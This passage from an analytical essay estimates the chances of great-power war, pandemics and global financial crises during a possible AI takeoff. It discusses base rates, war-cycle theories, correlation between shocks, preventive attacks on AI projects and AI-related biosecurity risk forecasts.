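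Worldwide, the starts of conflicts did fit a constant rate within each of five eras. Both findings can be true because the worldwide record combines hundreds of pairs of countries, whose bursts of conflict come at different times and even out. The world wars are the exception, because alliances pulled many pairs into each war at the same time. As a result, too many intervals were about as long as the gap between the two wars, and the power law fitted better when the team removed the intervals connected with them.

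None of these tests covers pandemics or banking crises, but the earlier counts allow a rough check. It includes the great-power wars on the Correlates of War list, pandemics that killed about a million people or more, and financial crises in countries with at least 20% of world output. It leaves out the 1914 panic. Between 1890 and 2019, four of the 13 decades had more than one kind of shock, compared with 2.5 expected if the three were independent. If the 13 decades instead run from 1895 to 2024, only one does, and the expected number is still 2.5. With so few events, the apparent clustering depends on where the decades begin.

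### Fifty-year war cycles

If wars came in regular cycles, a forecaster could do better than assume a constant rate. Goldstein divided the deaths in great-power wars since 1495 into ten cycles, seven of which lasted between 44 and 65 years. The peaks include the last phase of the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. He matched them to "long waves", rises and falls in prices and production that some economists believe last about half a century.

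From 1495 to 1892, great-power wars killed about six times as many soldiers per year during economic upswings as during downswings. Wars during upswings were larger but hardly more frequent, with 31 in upswings and 27 in downswings over the full record to 1975. In Goldstein's theory, growth gives states more money for war and more reason to compete for resources. Large wars then push up prices and hold back growth until peace allows a recovery.

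Goldstein extended the pattern in *The Past and the Future*, a chapter of his 1988 book, and suggested a "danger zone" for great-power war from about 2000 to 2030. He put the highest risk in the 2020s, although he insisted that this was not a prediction. The evidence for the underlying cycle is poor, even though the projection looks impressive now that forecasters are worried about Taiwan.

The most recent case does not fit, because the Second World War came only about 25 years after the First. Goldstein's own test for a cycle of fixed length found a peak at 50 to 60 years that was, at best, barely significant at the 5% level. The political scientist Nathaniel Beck objected that a cycle must have a fixed length, and Goldstein replied that social cycles are repeating sequences whose length can vary. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, largely sides with Beck, because almost any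 random series would count as cyclical under Goldstein's definition.

Silverberg also retested Goldstein's data and found no fifty-year cycle. He explains that researchers often see one because, in a series where high and low spells tend to persist, the strongest apparent cycle is about half as long as the record. A century or so of economic statistics will therefore appear to have a cycle of 50 to 60 years.

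*Cycles in Politics* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Soares, 2011) gave the theory a fairer test with wavelets, a method that allows the length of a cycle to change over time. It found a 60-year cycle from the early 1700s to the mid-1800s, significant at the 10% level, and a cycle of about 30 years in the twentieth century. Neither is a sound basis for a forecast, because the 60-year cycle had time to repeat only about twice and the 30-year cycle depends on the two world wars.

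Silverberg found that war deaths are far more clustered than chance would produce. Part of the reason is that Goldstein, who compiled the data, had only a total for each war and spread it across the years of fighting, so every long war appears as a run of bloody years. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that one war leads to another.

### The chance of at least one shock

The evidence supports some dependence between shocks but doesn't measure it, so it is useful to calculate how much it could matter. Suppose the ten-year chances are 9% for a great-power war, 18% for a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 and 25% for a global financial crisis. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

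1 − (0.91 × 0.82 × 0.75) = 44%

If the three shocks are not independent, the chance of at least one in a decade could be anywhere from 25% to 52%. It is 25% if wars and pandemics happen only in decades that also have a financial crisis, and 52%, the sum of the three chances, if no two of the shocks ever happen in the same decade.

The best-supported link is from war to financial crisis. The First World War set off a global financial crisis and the Second did not. If that one-in-two rate holds for great-power wars in general, the chance of both a war and a crisis in the same decade is 4.5%, twice what it would be if the two were independent. The chance of a war, a crisis or both is then 9% + 25% − 4.5%, or 29.5%, which leaves a 70.5% chance of neither. Multiplying by the 82% chance of no pandemic gives a 58% chance of no shock and a 42% chance of at least one.

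The table repeats the calculation with a 6% chance of a pandemic, near the bottom of the defensible range.

| How the shocks relate | At least one (pandemic 18%) | Two or more (pandemic 18%) | At least one (pandemic 6%) | Two or more (pandemic 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same decade | 52% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 44% | 8% | 36% | 4% |
| Half of wars bring a crisis | 42% | 9% | 34% | 6% |
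| As much overlap as possible | 25% | 18% | 25% | 9% |

Clustering doesn't change the chance of each kind of shock, so it lowers the chance of at least one in a decade. If more of the crises happen in decades that also have wars, fewer happen in other decades. The average number of kinds of shock per decade is 0.52 in every row with the higher pandemic figure, regardless of clustering.

The 25% for financial crises leaves out the panic of 1914. If wartime panics are added to that figure, the chance of at least one shock stays at 44%, because the war already counts as one, but the chance of two or more rises to about 9%.

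The choice between the two pandemic figures changes the estimated chance of at least one shock by eight percentage points, while accounting for the link from war to financial crisis changes it by only two. Forecasters estimating this chance should therefore work more on the estimate for each shock than on how the shocks relate.

For shocks severe enough to delay AI by a year, better inputs are 9% for war, 3.4% for a pandemic on the scale of 1918 and 12% for a financial crisis like those of 1931 and 2008. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 23% and the chance of two or more is 2%. If half of wars bring a financial crisis, those chances are 19% and 5%. The chance of two or more matters because a government already paying for a major war may be unable to support its economy as generously as many governments did in 2020.

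## Whether past frequencies apply while AI transforms the world

If wars, pandemics and financial crises continue at their historical rates, a two-year takeoff has about a 5% chance of meeting a shock severe enough to delay it by a year, and a fifteen-year takeoff has a 32% chance. But those rates come from a world that changed far more slowly than some forecasters now expect. If the risk depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass, a short takeoff is as likely to meet such a shock as a long one. The history of earlier transformations mostly counts against that view, so the evidence supports raising the estimates only moderately, for instance from 9% to between 11% and 13% for a great-power war within ten years.

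### How long the takeoff might last

Forecasts of AI progress moved much earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs, even if it could replace the AIs with the world's best human team. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the team member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

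Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that other advances will follow so quickly. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. Extra computing power for experiments could also explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates from their answers that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

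Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally on real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

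All these dates concern what AI can do. Transforming the economy also requires new factories, power stations and laws, so it will probably take longer. Two years is a reasonable window for automating AI research, and five to fifteen years is still reasonable for the whole takeoff.

| Shock | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 2% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 | 3% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
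| Pandemic on the scale of 1918 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Global financial crisis like 1931 or 2008 | 3% | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| War, 1918-scale pandemic or global financial crisis | 5% | 12% | 23% | 32% |
| Sharp fall in AI investment | 25% | 30% | 40% | 45% |

The row that combines three shocks treats them as independent. The risk of a fall in AI investment barely depends on the length of the window, because the boom is already under way and most of the danger comes early. But a 25% chance of a fall within two years is probably too high, given how much construction the companies have already committed to.

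### The calendar and the pace of change

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

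MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment suggests two ways to estimate how often wars would happen, though they do not make an estimate themselves. In Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in a century and a 5% to 6% chance in a decade. If war risk depends on how much time passes, the chance during a ten-year takeoff is 5% to 6%, however much technology changes. If it depends on how much technology changes, a decade that contains a century of change has a 43% chance of such a war. If the same change took two years, the first estimate would fall to about 1% and the second would stay at 43%.

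There are many possibilities between these two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate the danger of having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, from the danger of developing a new one, such as an experiment in a virology laboratory. They study catastrophes that would permanently end civilisation or ruin it, but a simplified version of their formula also works for wars:

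yearly risk = normal yearly risk × speed^z

Here speed is the pace of technological advance as a multiple of its normal pace, and z measures how strongly the risk responds to speed. At z = 0 the risk depends only on how many years pass, and at z = 1 it depends on how much technology advances. The table applies the formula to ten years at ten times the normal speed.

| z | Yearly risk multiplied by | War as deadly as the Second World War within ten years |
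|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 43% |

Values above 1 are also possible, if several risky developments at once are more dangerous than the same developments one after another.

For any z below 1, a century's worth of change carries less total risk if it happens quickly, because the world is exposed to each danger for less time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue from this that faster progress often lowers total risk. But they also give an example in which technology accelerates while safety policies improve no faster than before, and total risk rises.

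People and governments will not speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many things that lead to war, such as elections, successions and building fleets, would still take as long as they do now, which is a reason to keep applying past frequencies per calendar year. But leaders would have less time to understand each new weapon, which is a reason to estimate a higher risk.

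### What earlier transformations did to the rates

The speed of economic and technical change has varied enough to allow a rough test of whether faster change raises the risk of war. Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by about 0.5% a year from 1820 to 1870 and by about 2.9% a year from 1950 to 1973. If war risk rose in proportion to the pace of change, wars should have been five or six times as common in the later period.

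The spread of industry did not bring a fivefold increase in war. Levy's list has half as many great-power wars in each of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as in the eighteenth. The conventional wars in Project Mars began about 40% less often after 1950 than before. Braumoeller found that states used force more often during the Cold War than in most earlier periods, but the difference was far less than fivefold.

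Industrialisation made the largest wars deadlier, because railways and factories let states arm and supply millions of soldiers. Counting great-power wars therefore misses part of technology's effect on the risk. Nuclear weapons came from very rapid technical change and probably made great-power war less likely, so the calm after 1950 could reflect one fortunate invention rather than the usual effect of such change.

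Modern medicine greatly reduced deaths from infectious disease but did not stop pandemics from starting. In the United States, these deaths fell from about 800 per 100,000 people in 1900 to fewer than 40 in 1980. One pandemic that killed about a million people or more began in the 55 years from 1890 to 1944, and three have begun in the 82 years since. That is too few to show that such pandemics have become more frequent, but there is no sign that they have become less frequent. None of the three later pandemics killed as large a share of the world's population as the one in 1918.

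Banking crises almost disappeared between 1940 and 1970, when regulation was strict, even though those years included the fastest economic growth on record. In that period, policy affected the frequency of banking crises far more than the pace of change did.

This history favours the view that the risk of war depends on calendar time rather than the pace of change, but it includes no tenfold acceleration, so it cannot rule out the other view. Giving 90% weight to calendar time and 10% to the pace of change seems reasonable. In a decade of tenfold acceleration, those weights raise the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War from 5.5% to 9%, and the chance of any great-power war from 9% to 13%. If the acceleration itself has only a 50% chance of happening, the chance of any great-power war is 11%. With a 30% weight on the pace of change, the 13% would become 22%. Events are unlikely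 to settle the question in time, because even a large change in the risk of war could take a century to detect.

### Preventive war

The most specific reason to expect more wars is that a state may attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that great powers use this threat to deter each other from racing to superintelligence. They call the result MAIM, for "mutual assured AI malfunction", because each side could sabotage the other's projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against such threats and recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead.

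Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse what would make such an attack more or less likely. For an attack to make sense, a government must believe that AI will soon shift the balance of power, that an attack would prevent this shift, and that a war would be less bad than falling behind. The last two conditions are hard to meet when the rival has nuclear weapons, data centres in many places and copies of its software elsewhere.

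The closest precedents for an attack on a rival's AI project are the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. American officials discussed attacking each programme before its first nuclear test (1949 for the Soviet Union and 1964 for China) but decided against it. With the Jeffreys prior, no attacks in two cases gives a 17% chance of an attack in the next, but the true figure could plausibly be above 50%. The chance of a great-power war would be lower than the chance of an attack, because a cyberattack or a single act of sabotage could damage an AI project without killing 1,000 people.

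Experts also disagree about when the danger would be greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes competing views on whether the worst risks come from the uncertain period before human-level AI or from the race itself. If the first view is right, much of the risk would come early in the takeoff, possibly while Taiwan still makes most of the advanced chips.

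AI could also make war less likely. Better intelligence might reassure each side about the other's plans, and AI advisers might help leaders avoid mistakes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will pay more for safety. These benefits depend on governments trusting the tools during a crisis, and that trust may take longer to develop than the tools.

The risk of preventive war is one of the main reasons to consider the pace of change at all. A forecaster who has already raised the estimate from 9% to 13% would count that risk twice by raising it again for the same reason.

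### Engineered pathogens: an adjustment with numbers

Forecasters have directly estimated AI's effect on pandemic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

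*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimate assumes that AI helps many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack.

A later experiment randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI had completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw this result.

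The second group of forecasters kept its risk estimate near 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the test that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. Skill at answering questions about experiments may matter less than the experts had assumed. But the experiment used models from mid-2025, and current models are much stronger. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would put the yearly risk at about 0.7%.

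A forecaster can use these figures to adjust the base rate if the multiplier applies only to epidemics that people cause. Since 1890, pandemics with at least 100,000 deaths have happened at a rate of 3.65% a year. Suppose 0.3 percentage points of this come from human causes and AI multiplies that part by five. The human-caused part then rises to 1.5% a year and the total to 4.85%, which raises the ten-year probability by only about a quarter, from 31% to 38%.

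The last column of the table assumes that one in five of the additional epidemics reaches the scale of the 1918 influenza pandemic, because one of the five epidemics since 1890 did.

| Assumption about AI | Human-caused risk per year | At least 100,000 deaths within ten years | Scale of 1918 within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.3% | 31% | 3.4% |
| Helps novices make influenza, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 31% | 3.6% |
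| Makes novices five times as successful | 0.7% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Matches top virologists, as first forecast | 1.5% | 38% | 5.7% |

The safeguards in the second row are protections that stop users from tricking AI models into helping, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The experts put the yearly risk without these safeguards at 1.25%. A fair estimate is close to the third row, or about 4% for a pandemic on the scale of 1918. It would be too low if engineered viruses were usually deadlier than natural ones.

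AI could offset some of the increase by spotting unusual clusters of cases sooner and designing vaccines within days. But testing, manufacturing and approving those vaccines would still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

### Financial crises

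AI affects the risk of a financial crisis mainly through the boom in AI investment. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Wachter and Wachter (2026) conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. A successful AI takeoff would make their debts easier to repay, but it could also bankrupt older companies whose work AI does more cheaply, leaving the older companies' banks with the losses.

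There is a 10% chance that the AI boom ends in a banking crisis. If a third of that is not already included in the 12% chance of a global financial crisis, the 12% rises to about 15%. New regulation could lower the figure by more than AI raises it, as the calm after 1940 suggests.

### The case for discarding base rates

Some people think historical frequencies are useless now because no past decade contained machines that could outperform the best human experts, so no reference class really fits. Forecasters who relied on the past have also done badly on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,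 in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" where methods that work well in every other field seem to fail, although some experts disagree. Alexander also notes that AI forecasting programs now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that a test about a year ago found them significantly worse at conditional ones. The chance of war if AI transforms the world is a conditional question, so the programs may not forecast it as well as they do ordinary questions.

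These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about wars, pandemics and banking crises, because rapid AI progress has so far changed the rest of the world slowly. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but Todd finds that most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

A forecaster who discards the base rate needs another number to replace it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the past is no guide and, having no better idea, puts the chance of a severe shock within ten years at 50% in that case. Averaging this with the historical 23%, weighted by the probability of each case, gives 28%. To reach 40%, the forecaster would need to put the chance that the past is irrelevant at more than 60%, or have a specific reason to expect disaster.

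The objection is also weaker for the start of a takeoff than for the end. If AI automates its own research in 2027 or 2028, governments, hospitals and banks will still be operating much as they do today, so historical rates should describe those years fairly well. The rates are least reliable for the later part of a ten- or fifteen-year window, when AI may have changed how armies fight, how quickly laboratories can make a vaccine and who lends to whom.
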